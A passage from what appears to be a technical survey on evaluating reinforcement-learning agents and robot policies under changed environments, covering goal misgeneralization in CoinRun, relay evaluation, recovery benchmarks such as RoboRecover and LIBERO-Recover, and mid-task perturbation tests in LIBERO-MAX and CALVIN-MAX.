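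In Kangaroo and DonkeyKong, people improved greatly, but PPO scored nothing even after training on the changed versions. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, and punching monkeys along the way also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys brings in 4.5 times as many points as the goal in the game's manual, so the original agent had learned what the score rewarded. Removing the monkeys removed its main source of points. A new agent has nothing to learn from, because random play never reaches the points that remain. The agent did learn to reach the joey when it started some games on higher floors. The original agent scored zero because it had never learned to climb to the joey, not because it had lost a skill. The changed game is easier only for a player who already knows what to do.

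*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) makes it much faster to check retrained agents. It rebuilds more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, where PPO can train for 100 million steps from images in under an hour. It also allows edits that HackAtari cannot make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game does not keep in memory. PPO agents again mostly did worse on changed versions of 15 games. The rebuilt games are not exact copies, and agents trained on the originals cannot be transferred to them directly, so these results concern newly trained agents.

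### A capable agent with the wrong goal

The DQN in Amidar stood still, and PPO in the changed Pong missed the ball. An agent can also remain capable in a changed environment but earn little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this *goal misgeneralization* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure generalization, with a practically unlimited supply of levels. In every level, the player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places after training. The agent still got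 past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Witty and colleagues would call a level with the coin in the middle an unreachable state, because nothing the player does in training can put the coin there.

This failure and incompetence can produce the same return. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points, and one agent heads for every coin but dies on the way in 41% of levels. Another finishes every level but runs past the coin in 41% of them. Both average 5.9 points. More practice with obstacles might help the first agent but would not help the second.

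A fairly good score can hide an agent's failure to adapt to a change. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that after the coin moved, a standard agent got it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie on the way. The standard agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

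Evaluators need to record more than the return. Langosco and colleagues recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end of the level without the coin. They counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. They also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end missed somewhat fewer coins than this baseline predicts, so they did not ignore coins completely.

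*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar check. In levels where the intended goal and a suspected wrong goal differ, it measures the return for each. A low return for the intended goal and a high return for the wrong one point to goal misgeneralization. If both are low, the agent is probably incompetent. The evaluator first has to guess what the wrong goal is, and several guesses may fit. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading right or towards a tall wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

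Their formal definition avoids guessing a single goal. It compares how probable the agent's runs are under two broad assumptions: that the policy pursues some reward function R, or that it is an arbitrary policy d. Each probability is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over policies d

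where τ is a run and η is the prior weight. If the reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average, the definition counts the case as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues computed these sums for a small grid world. For a game like CoinRun there are far too many reward functions and policies, so in practice evaluators rely on counts and on suspected goals.

More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Agents in a maze game needed more variety. They kept going to the top right corner unless the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large. Nobody can yet predict from such cases how much variety a new task needs. *Understanding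 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem, and tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 changed environments each to learn how training shapes the goal an agent pursues.

### Generalization or transfer?

Witty and colleagues would not have counted some of these tests as tests of generalization. In a footnote, they say that changing the transition function is better called *transfer learning*, the reuse of old learning for a new task. After an edit to the state alone, an agent can get back to states it knows, where its old policy still works, but new rules can change which action is best even in a state that looks familiar. On this view, a Pong opponent that stands still and traffic that stops are new tasks, and an agent that scores low on them has only not learned them yet.

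Their own edits do not fit this distinction perfectly. A player who starts in a new place can walk back to a familiar one, but an added line segment stays on the board, so the agent never again sees the exact board it trained on. As with the polished floor, the label also depends on whether the property that was changed, here the opponent's stillness, counts as part of the state.

Coping with a change immediately and learning quickly after it seem to be different abilities, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. Witty and colleagues gave the enemies in the game Amidar a new way of moving and retrained only the later layers of their agents' networks. The agents that had coped best with edited states did not consistently learn the new game best.

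Whether a drop in score reveals a fault depends on what the agent could have known. When Pong is changed so that the opponent stands still, the ball moves as it always did. A policy that follows the ball should still return it, so an agent that misses has learned to rely on something else. JAXtari also lets researchers turn a game's bonuses into penalties. Training could not have taught the agent to avoid them, so collecting them in its first game after the change is not a fault. Researchers can judge how well it copes only from later games, and only if it can learn from the penalties.

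## Starting an agent from the middle of another run

An evaluator can also produce an unfamiliar state without editing the game, by letting another agent, a person or a deliberately disturbed policy act for a while. As with an edited state, the evaluator has to check that the task can still be done from there. The evaluator then hands control to the agent under test and counts how often it fails. In the corridor, someone could drive the delivery robot past door 9 to door 11 and let go. The robot would pass if it turned back and delivered the parcel.

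These tests differ mainly in who produces the starting states and how the evaluator checks that the task is still possible from them. Either choice can change a policy's score by more than the usual difference between two policies.

### Relay evaluation

Witty and colleagues had already let one agent take over another's game of Amidar. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) turned the idea into a standard test called *relay evaluation*. One of its motivating cases is a self-driving system that takes over from a person mid-journey and must continue safely from whatever state the car is in.

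They call a state s *controllable* if there is a run with a high return that passes through s at some step t, where

t ≤ T − L

Here T is the length of the run and L is the number of steps the tested agent must survive after the handover. The condition on t excludes states too close to the end of a run to leave time for the test. Lan and colleagues used L = 500 in runs of 1,000 steps.

No one can search all possible runs for a good one, so the evaluator takes states from runs that turned out well. These runs come from "strangers", agents trained independently of the agent under test. This method finds only some of the controllable states, because others, such as those where a robot has stumbled but could still recover, are rare in the best runs of a good agent.

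Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents, ten with each of four methods on each of four simulated bodies. They ran each agent 200 times, kept the 100 runs with the highest returns, and sampled five states from each run. This gave 500 states per agent from which to start other agents. An agent started from one of these states failed if the simulator ended its run within 500 steps, normally because the body had fallen over.

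The table covers three of the training methods. In each cell, the first number is how often agents failed when they continued from their own states, and the second is how often they failed when they continued from those of other agents trained with the same method.

| Body | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (human-like) | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
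| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

Both cases use the same environment, training method and task, and differ only in the random seed of the agent that ran the first part. The first numbers are low, so the states were safe for at least one agent.

The gaps on Ant are small, probably because a four-legged body is hard to topple. An unfamiliar state is much more harmful when one wrong movement ends the run. Agents with the same training also varied widely, and the 38.0% for SAC on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 33.9 points.

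The fourth method, which trains agents to withstand altered observations, did not reliably help. When started from states that ordinary PPO agents had reached, its agents failed less often than PPO agents on Humanoid (63.2% against 81.6%) but slightly more often on Walker2d (75.1% against 70.1%).

Lan and colleagues saw that each Humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over from another must therefore first move the body into its own posture without falling. The timing of the failures fits this explanation. SAC agents failed on 30.7% of other SAC agents' states within 100 steps, and on only 38.0% within 500.

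The failure rate also depends on the strangers. When the strangers were SAC agents trained with randomly chosen settings, the same SAC agents failed on only 16.6% of these strangers' states. Lan and colleagues suspect that some of these strangers ran more slowly and were easier to take over from. Two relay scores are therefore comparable only if the strangers were the same.

### Warning signs and a remedy

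The Amidar agent always predicted too much reward in unfamiliar states, whereas the SAC agents on Humanoid predicted too little. Their average predicted value was 590 in their own states, 305 in other SAC agents' states where they went on to succeed, and 103 in those where they failed. A low prediction could therefore be a warning of failure, but only a rough one, because the last two figures have standard deviations of 182 and 136 and the ranges overlap. On Hopper the averages were 355 before success and 337 before failure, too close to be much use.

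Lan and colleagues used these predictions to improve training. The most direct remedy is to start some training runs from states that other agents reached. SAC's failure rate on Humanoid rose from 38.0% to 55.7% when those states came from only one other agent, perhaps because SAC learned that agent's habits. With states from eight other agents, the failure rate fell to 11.4%, but training eight extra agents takes a lot of computation.

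Their less resource-intensive method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, starts the agent from states in its own earlier runs. An agent moves differently early in training than it does later, so its old runs contain states that it no longer visits. In about nine of every ten training runs, the method draws five stored states that were followed by good rewards, picks the one with the lowest predicted value and lets the agent act from there for 100 steps. This cut the failure rate on other SAC agents' states to 5.8% with the same amount of experience, and the agent's ordinary return did not fall. When the method used one random old state instead of choosing among five, the failure rate was 19.7%.

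The new agents still failed on 25.2% of the states from Humanoid agents trained to withstand altered observations, down from 83.8%. As with PPO's training on the changed Pong, this improvement suggests that the original agents mainly lacked practice.

### RoboRecover

The states in relay evaluation come from runs that were going well, but a robot arm that has dropped a bowl has to undo some damage before it can continue. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) provides 2,000 scenarios that call for this kind of recovery, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, the set of two-armed tasks. On each platform, 800 are for training and 200 for testing.

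Each scenario stores the starting scene, the instruction and the actions that led to the problem state. The simulator recreates that state by resetting the scene and replaying the actions. The policy under test then takes over with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps. Its memory starts empty, so even a policy that keeps a history has no record of the earlier actions.

The deviations come from three sources:

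- *Natural* scenarios come from failed runs of ordinary policies. All the RoboTwin scenarios are of this kind, but only 42 of the 200 LIBERO test scenarios are.
- *Action-perturbed* scenarios, 127 of the LIBERO test set, come from runs in which random noise disturbed the arm's movements during the first 150 steps.
- *Human-constructed* scenarios, the other 31, come from operators who steered the arm into rare kinds of trouble and then completed the task to show that it was possible.

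Three annotators watched each run and chose the point where a problem had become persistent. They labelled the stage of the task (approach, contact, move or place) and the problem, such as a wrong target or a lost grasp.

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran four reference policies five times each on every scenario and kept it only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 trials succeeded. They then filtered out inaccurate replays, since a small error in a contact can leave an object in the wrong place. The gripper and the objects had to end up within 2 millimetres of their original positions, and the last camera images had to be almost identical to the originals.

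The table gives LIBERO success rates from normal starts and from the recovery scenarios. The last column lists published LIBERO-Plus scores, which may come from different versions of the same models.

| Policy | Normal start | Recovery | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% | 85.7% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% | 51.5% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% | 82.2% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% | none |
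| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% | 78.5% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% | 53.6% |

Of the six policies, UnifoLM does best from normal starts but ranks only fourth in recovery. Its recovery rate is 16.4 points below π0.5's (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 23.8), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Fast-WAM has the lowest listed score on LIBERO-Plus but the second-highest recovery rate. A preset test would have been a poor guide to how well these policies recover from trouble in the middle of a task.

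The scenarios were still solvable. A human operator who took over in 50 of the LIBERO scenarios completed 82% of them, and between them, the six policies solved 199 of the 200 at least once.

Recovery also depends on the kind of problem. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of cases where the arm was badly placed while approaching an object, but in only 22% where this happened while setting one down. Fast-WAM recovered in 65% of the setting-down cases.

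### Whose failures the test contains

Li, Zhao and colleagues recorded which of four policies had produced each scenario on RoboTwin. Each policy recovered in 15% to 20% of the scenarios derived from its own failures. In each of these four sets of scenarios, another policy recovered in 58% to 70%.

The second range overstates the contrast because it uses the best of five alternatives, chosen after the results were known. The average of the five lies between 45% and 57%, depending on the group. That is still far above 20%, but the gap has two possible explanations. A policy may be worst at undoing its own mistakes because it still has the habit that caused them. The selection of scenarios would also produce a gap, even without such a habit.

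Suppose a policy gets into two kinds of trouble equally often, and recovers from one kind 80% of the time and from the other 20% of the time. Its true recovery rate is 50%. If an evaluator collects only the runs it failed, one in five will be of the first kind and four in five of the second. On a fresh attempt at these scenarios, the policy will succeed in

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of them. A second policy that is equally good overall, but whose strengths have nothing to do with the first policy's, would score 50%. The scenarios in *RoboRecover* went through this kind of selection, since natural ones come from failed runs and the annotators discarded any deviation that the policy later put right by itself.

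The difficulty filter widens the gap. If a policy fails all five trials on its own scenario, the scenario stays in the test only if the other reference policies succeed at least twice, so the filter removes scenarios that the other policies also fail.

Excluding each policy's own failures changes the RoboTwin results considerably. The last column below shows the results without those failures, calculated from each group's published success rates and its number of scenarios.

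| Policy | Normal start | All scenarios | Own failures | Other policies' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 54.3% | 49.8% | 17.8% | 54.2% |
| LingBot-VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% | 19.8% | 48.5% |
| SmolVLA | 42.7% | 33.0% | 17.3% | 44.2% |
| π0.5 | 34.5% | 32.6% | 15.2% | 39.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 81.0% | 49.3% | none in the test | 49.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 83.8% | 59.5% | none in the test | 59.5% |

X-VLA, SmolVLA and π0.5 do about as well from the middle of another policy's failed run as they do from a normal start. Their apparent loss comes entirely from scenarios taken from their own failed runs. Fast-WAM loses 32 points and LingBot-VA loses 24, although none of the scenarios came from their runs, so the bias does not explain everything. These two also have the most room to drop, because they seldom fail from a normal start.

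The same effect can change a ranking. On the 42 natural LIBERO scenarios, Cosmos-Policy leads π0.5 by 70.5% to 58.1%. Twelve of the 42 came from π0.5's own failures and none from Cosmos-Policy's. On the other 30, π0.5 leads by about 69% to 62%, though 30 scenarios are too few to tell which is better.

Filtering by reference policies also sets the overall difficulty in advance. The filter removed every scenario in which the four reference policies together succeeded in more than 90% of trials. The same four average 92.5% from normal, unfiltered LIBERO starts, so some drop was certain before the test began. UnifoLM's 48.00% can fairly be compared with other policies' scores on the same scenarios, but it does not estimate how often UnifoLM would recover from a slip in ordinary use, where recovery is often easy and sometimes impossible.

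The choice of handover point also affects the score. π0.5's success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0% when Li, Zhao and colleagues started it 30 steps before the marked point.

An evaluator can avoid the bias towards particular policies by creating the difficult states directly, so that no policy is at a disadvantage for having supplied the failures. In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) shifted the gripper, moved an object or laid it on its side, usually around the moment of grasping. The success rate of a policy called UD-VLA fell from 91.3% to 56.3%, and their recovery method raised it to 74.0%. However, the displacements an evaluator designs may differ from those that real slips produce.

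### LIBERO-Recover

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, built a larger test, with 2,178 scenarios from 130 LIBERO tasks, all based on failures of six policies. A vision-language model watched each failed run and marked the moment of failure, and human reviewers checked its description of what the robot would have to do next. The scenarios have four levels:

1. The robot only needs to repeat the action, for example after a missed grasp that left the object where it was.
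2. It needs to change the action, because the object has moved or turned.
3. It must first restore the object, for example by setting a bowl upright.
4. It must first clear something that the original task did not involve, such as a bowl that now blocks the way to a bottle.

Liu and colleagues avoid replay errors by loading the saved simulator state instead of replaying actions. They then shift movable objects by up to 2 centimetres in each horizontal direction and set the gripper fully open or fully closed. They run ten trials per scenario, five with each gripper setting. The variation makes it harder to pass by luck, but the policy does not start from exactly the state that the failure produced. For example, a robot that was holding the wrong object may drop it when the gripper opens, which solves part of the problem or creates a new one.

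They report three measures. The *recovery success rate* is the share of trials in which the policy completes the original task. *Recovery degradation* compares performance before and after the failure:

RD = 1 − (M_post + ε) / (M_pre + ε)

where M_pre and M_post are the average performance in the two phases and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the Spatial tasks, the average over models fell from 15.0% to 6.7%, a degradation of 55%. *Recovery consistency* is 1 minus the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks. It needs to be read together with the success rate, since a policy that never recovered from anything would have a perfect consistency of 1. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy has the highest consistency, 0.88, and some of the lowest success rates.

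OpenVLA-OFT, which completes nearly all the normal tasks, averages 23.0% across the four groups of recovery tasks. Its results by level are:

| Tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 40.8% | 12.1% | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| Object | 56.4% | 41.9% | 25.1% | 7.9% |
| Goal | 56.9% | 30.8% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| LIBERO-100 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 10.1% | 0.0% |

All six models scored 0.0% on the fourth level of LIBERO-100. However, a higher level is not always harder for a given model. GR00T-N1.5 scored 13.2% on the second level of the Spatial tasks and 7.4% on the first.

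These scores are lower than those in *RoboRecover*, partly because Liu and colleagues had no difficulty filter. This keeps hard but realistic cases in the test, but it also weakens the evidence that every case is solvable. Human operators completed tasks from 413 failure scenarios, but Liu and colleagues used these for training and removed them from the test. For the test scenarios, the evidence is the reviewers' judgement that a proposed correction would work. A score of zero could therefore mean that the policies are weak or that some scenarios are close to impossible.

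Policies also recovered less often as Liu and colleagues had them carry out more actions between camera images, going from 4 to 32. Without a new image, a robot that has just missed a bowl will carry its empty gripper towards the plate, as some of these robots did.

### Testing a policy on its own failures

Starting a policy from its own failures biases a ranking against it, but an operator with only one policy may want that test. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 384 failures of a single version of π0.5 and restarted the policy from the midpoint of the interval in which each failure began. In the 240 failures from the three easier levels, the policy recovered 22.2% of the time, close to the 15% to 20% on RoboTwin.

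They then trained it on recordings of a human operator who had taken over after other failures of the same policy. Recovery rose to 51.9%. The same amount of further training on ordinary demonstrations gave 22.5%, so the gain came from the new recordings and not just from more training. But success from normal starts, across all five levels, fell from 43.9% to 14.0%. An evaluator who tested only recovery would have missed this drop and recommended the retrained policy. Success fell partly because the policy had learned slower movements and often ran out of time.

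Liu and colleagues mixed recovery recordings with the ordinary demonstrations for OpenVLA-OFT and found much smaller changes. Recovery rose from 23.0% to 25.4%, and success on normal tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6%.

The procedure also works for agents that write software. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models code that another agent had submitted as finished, although it still failed hidden tests. The models received the original request but no warning that the code was faulty. On one set of tasks, their success rates were 21 to 54 points lower than when they started from clean code, and the ranking of the models changed. Here the task was certainly still possible, because a model could have discarded the inherited work and started again, although none did.

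### From off-course states to changed environments

In all these robot tests, the states came from actions in an ordinary environment, and the ordinary rules still applied after the handover, so the tests are good evidence about changes that happen once and are over. If a passer-by knocks a bowl out of the gripper, the robot faces much the same problem as if it had dropped the bowl itself.

Relay tests are weaker evidence about changes that last. Suppose the delivery robot slides on polish and stops between doors 5 and 6. A relay test can put it at that spot on a dull floor, where one careful move brings it back in line with a door, but on the polished floor the same move makes it slide again. In the earlier two-region example, the test measures the agent's chance of returning from the unfamiliar region, but only under the old dynamics. It doesn't measure how often the change pushes the agent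 into that region.

An evaluator who can estimate that frequency can combine it with the recovery score. Suppose a one-off disturbance throws a share x of runs off course, into states like those in the LIBERO part of *RoboRecover*, and the other runs go as usual. The expected success rates are

UnifoLM: 98.83 − 50.83x

π0.5: 94.17 − 29.77x

The two are equal at x = 0.22, so UnifoLM is the better choice if the disturbance affects fewer than about 22% of runs, and π0.5 if it affects more. The accuracy of this calculation depends on how closely the test scenarios match the states that the disturbance actually causes.

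A robot's own mistakes cannot reproduce some changes. They can tip over a bottle that was already on the table, but they cannot put a new object there or make a bowl heavier. Witty and colleagues would call states with such changes unreachable. An evaluator could instead let one policy act on the polished floor and hand over to another without restoring the dull floor. The second policy would then have to cope with the unfamiliar state and the unfamiliar dynamics together, as it would in use.

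## Changing the world while a robot is acting

To test how a policy handles a disturbance as it happens, an evaluator can let the policy start the task as usual and change something partway through. A relay test, by contrast, begins after the disturbance is over. Simulators make mid-task changes practical because they can repeat a run up to the moment of the change and then continue it in different ways.

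### One change just before the grasp

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a change during the task in 8,000 cases, each consisting of two runs. In the Base run, the policy attempts the task and the evaluator records its actions. In the Dynamic run, the simulator restores the same starting state and repeats the recorded actions until the gripper first comes within 18 centimetres of the object it is about to handle. Then one thing changes and stays changed, and the policy takes over. Because these *paired runs* are identical up to the change, nothing that happened earlier can explain a difference in outcome. The scenes come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO and already contain preset changes, so even Base runs are harder than plain LIBERO.

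All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but only because its success rate was already low. It failed 56.1% of the cases it had solved without the change, the largest share of any policy. MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after the change, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. It failed 1,336 cases that it had solved in Base and solved 264 that it had failed there. A change can evidently make a borderline run succeed or fail, so the average over many pairs is better evidence than any single pair.

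The table gives the loss for each kind of change, averaged over the fourteen policies. Each kind has 1,000 cases, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Change | Average loss (points) | Range over policies |
|---|---|---|
| Target object moved | 39.9 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| Noise and blocked patches in the images | 29.7 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
| Destination moved | 27.9 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
| Camera shifted | 25.8 | −0.9 to 55.9 |
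| Five extra objects added | 11.8 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| Obstacle placed in the robot's path | 4.5 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Colours changed | 4.0 | 0.0 to 24.4 |
| Lighting changed | 1.3 | −0.7 to 7.6 |

Moving the target reduced success the most for eleven of the policies. X-VLA's success fell most when the camera shifted, while HiMem-WAM was unaffected by the same shift. Image noise cut Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%. The order of the rows also depends on how strong each change was. Each change had two fixed settings. π0.5's success after a camera shift differed by 35.6 points between them, but the two settings also used different scenes.

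### Using new images more often

One possible cause of these losses is the delay before a policy uses a new image. After the change, π0.5 typically carried out two more actions planned from the old scene, while Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM typically carried out seven.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues varied the number of actions between images for four policies, using 800 of the cases. π0.5's success rate was about 13 points lower in Dynamic runs than in Base runs, whether it received a new image every two, four or eight actions. X-VLA did worse when it used images more often. It succeeded in 60.4% of Base runs and 39.2% of Dynamic runs with an image every 16 actions, but in only 21.9% and 10.8% with an image every two. The drop from Base to Dynamic was smaller at the shorter interval because the policy already failed most Base runs. Across all 18 combinations of policy and interval, the drop was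 at least 11.1 points.

Delay therefore seems to be only part of the problem. In the recovery tests of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, policies did better with more frequent images. A robot that has just missed a bowl needs to notice the miss, but taking images often enough for this may also break up movements that the policy learned as a whole.

### What two runs cannot separate

Suppose a can moves ten centimetres while a robot is reaching for it, and the policy's success rate falls from 80% to 74%. The policy may be bad at grasping cans in the new place, in which case it would have failed just as often if the can had been there from the start. Or it may be able to grasp the can there, but fail because the arm is already moving towards the old place and the policy's memory still holds the old scene. More varied training layouts would be a natural remedy for the first problem, and faster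 replanning for the second.

A late change can also do less harm than an early one, because the robot has already done part of the task. Comparing a changed run with an unchanged one shows only the combined result of these effects.

To examine this for camera shifts, Zhang, Jin and colleagues gave three policies a further run in which the camera was already shifted when the task began.

| Policy | No added shift | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-run |
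|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three did better when the shift came later. X-VLA often could not find its way to the object in the shifted view. It solved 106 cases both without the shift and with a late one, but failed them with an early one. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 centimetres of the object. At a quarter of the strength, X-VLA still did better with a late shift, succeeding in 51.7% of runs compared with 36.0% with an early one.

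This comparison still mixes several factors. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) points out that a shift at the start alters the robot's whole path, so the two shifted runs do not share a history. The comparison also covers only one kind of change and three policies.

### Adding a third run

CALVIN-MAX, released in November 2026, uses a simulated table with blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and switches. It builds on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot carries out a chain of five instructions, with up to 360 steps for each. CALVIN clears the policy's memory whenever a new instruction begins and ends the chain at the first failure.

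Suppose the change affects the third instruction. All three runs of the case then share every action of the first two instructions, and differ as follows:

- *Base* continues without the change.
- *Pre* has the change in place from the moment the third instruction begins.
- *Mid* repeats Base until the robot is moving, usually until the gripper is within 6 centimetres of the object, and then receives the same change.

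If B, P and M are the success rates on the affected instruction in these three runs, then

M − B = (P − B) + (M − P)

The left side is the total effect of the change. P − B is the *configuration effect*, the effect of working in the changed world from the start of the instruction. M − P is the *timing effect*, the additional effect of the change happening while the robot is moving.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of cases without a change, 70% with the change from the start and 74% with the change mid-motion. The total effect is −6 points, combining a configuration effect of −10 and a timing effect of +4. The changed world is difficult for this policy, but the progress it made before the change helps some runs succeed. A second policy might score 80%, 78% and 74%. Its total effect is also −6, but its configuration effect is −2 and its timing effect is −4. Comparing only Base and Mid would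 not distinguish the two policies.

The benchmark has 7,828 cases. They include the eight changes from LIBERO-MAX, two changes to the robot (a push on the arm and a block slipping from the gripper) and a change of instruction. No policy has run all the cases. Pakdamansavoji used 672 cases to form hypotheses, froze the hypotheses and the analysis code, and then ran each of ten policies on 1,526 other cases.

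The main measure, the difference in timing effect between two groups of changes, averaged 9.3 points on the first set of cases and 6.0 on the held-out set. Estimates often shrink this way when researchers choose a hypothesis because it fits data they already have. The plan was in an internal record, though, so outsiders can't verify its date.

### Losses and timing effects

All ten policies' success rates on the affected instruction fell, by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points over the eight changes shared with LIBERO-MAX. The effects below are also in percentage points and may differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded success rates.

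| Policy | Base | Pre | Mid | Configuration effect | Timing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 92.7% | 84.6% | 88.2% | −8.1 | +3.6 |
| Seer-Large | 85.1% | 77.3% | 79.6% | −7.8 | +2.3 |
| X-VLA | 81.8% | 69.6% | 73.2% | −12.2 | +3.6 |
| MoDE | 79.3% | 71.2% | 73.6% | −8.1 | +2.5 |
| π0.5 | 75.0% | 69.0% | 70.0% | −6.0 | +1.0 |
| UniVLA | 71.5% | 59.8% | 61.7% | −11.7 | +1.9 |
| GR-1 | 66.5% | 53.4% | 56.6% | −13.1 | +3.2 |
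| OpenVLA-OFT | 57.2% | 45.2% | 47.5% | −12.0 | +2.3 |
| RoboFlamingo | 51.4% | 44.7% | 47.0% | −6.7 | +2.3 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.1% | −7.6 | +1.5 |

These losses look small beside those in LIBERO-MAX, partly because in many cases nothing changed. If a chain fails before the affected instruction, or the simulator finds no valid way to make the change, the case keeps its Base result in all three runs. The change took place in 45% to 81% of cases, depending on the policy. Dividing each loss by that share gives about 6 points for FLOWER and 17 for OpenVLA-OFT. It also alters some comparisons, since X-VLA loses more than 3D Diffuser Actor overall (8.6 points against 6.1) but less where the change took place (about 11.5 against 13.7).

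The effect of timing depends on what changes. Pakdamansavoji calls a change *perceptual* if it alters what the robot sees, such as a camera shift, image noise, new lighting, new colours or extra objects. *Physical* changes move the target or the destination, block the path, or disturb the robot. In the cases where the change took place, perceptual changes reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they began mid-motion than when they were present from the start (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.4), and the estimated difference was in the same direction for every policy. Image noise and extra objects accounted for most of the difference.

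For physical changes, the estimated timing effect was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9. The study detected no effect, but a drop of up to about 2 points remains possible. Two real effects could also be cancelling out, if earlier progress helps some runs and the robot's commitment to the old scene hurts others.

The main test, fixed in advance, compared the two groups and found a difference of 6.0 points. This difference is well supported for the ten policies together but was significant for only four of them individually. Three versions of MoDE that differed only in their training seed varied by about 4 points on the exploratory cases, so small differences between policies mean little here.

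For blocks that moved before the grasp, Pakdamansavoji checked whether policies failed because they kept reaching for the old position. Most of the failing policies moved towards the block's new position and still failed. Only 27 of 150 failed runs passed within 3 centimetres of the old position, as did 61 of 463 successful runs.

### Sending the robot back to the start

A policy copes better with a spoiled image when it arrives late, perhaps because a robot that is already close to a block has less left to do with bad images. To test this explanation, Pakdamansavoji added a fourth run. It follows Mid up to the change and leaves the world changed, but moves the arm back to where it was when the instruction began and returns the policy's memory to what it held then.

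If the benefit comes from progress already made, this *rewound* run should lose it. The test required Mid to succeed more often than the rewound run. It also required the rewound run's success rate to be within 3 points of Pre's, with the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference inside that range.

All ten policies passed the first part, with differences of 3.0 to 20.4 points, but only MoDE, X-VLA and Seer-Large passed both parts. For most of the others, the rewound run did worse than Pre, largely because it had fewer steps left. Steps used before the change still counted toward its limit of 360, so it typically had 28 to 66 fewer than Pre. When Pakdamansavoji later held Pre to the same number of steps, the gap for 3D Diffuser Actor shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3, and only UniVLA still had a gap of more than 2 points. This check came after the results, so it supports the explanation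 but doesn't change which policies passed.

Passing the first part of the test is weak evidence by itself. On the cases in this test, π0.5 gained only 0.2 points from a late change, so rewinding had almost no benefit to remove. Mid still beat its rewound run by 3.0 points, because the rewound run scored 2.8 points below Pre. Having fewer steps explains only about 1 of those 2.8 points. The second part of the test guards against such cases, so the three full passes are the strongest evidence.

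Another run discarded only the actions that the policy had planned before the change. For X-VLA, this removed 4.7 of the 6.2 points by which Mid beat its rewound run. X-VLA carries out 20 actions between images, and a plan made from the last clean image is still good when only the image is spoiled, but may be wrong if the block has moved. A robot that dropped its plan at every sign of change would therefore discard useful plans under image noise.

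### The next instruction

A policy that completes the affected instruction must then carry out the next one in the changed world. Pakdamansavoji measured success on that next instruction, using only cases in which the policy had completed the affected one both with and without the change. All ten policies succeeded less often after the change. UniVLA had the largest drop, 16.8 points (from 89.0% to 72.2%), while Seer-Large dropped 5.0 points.

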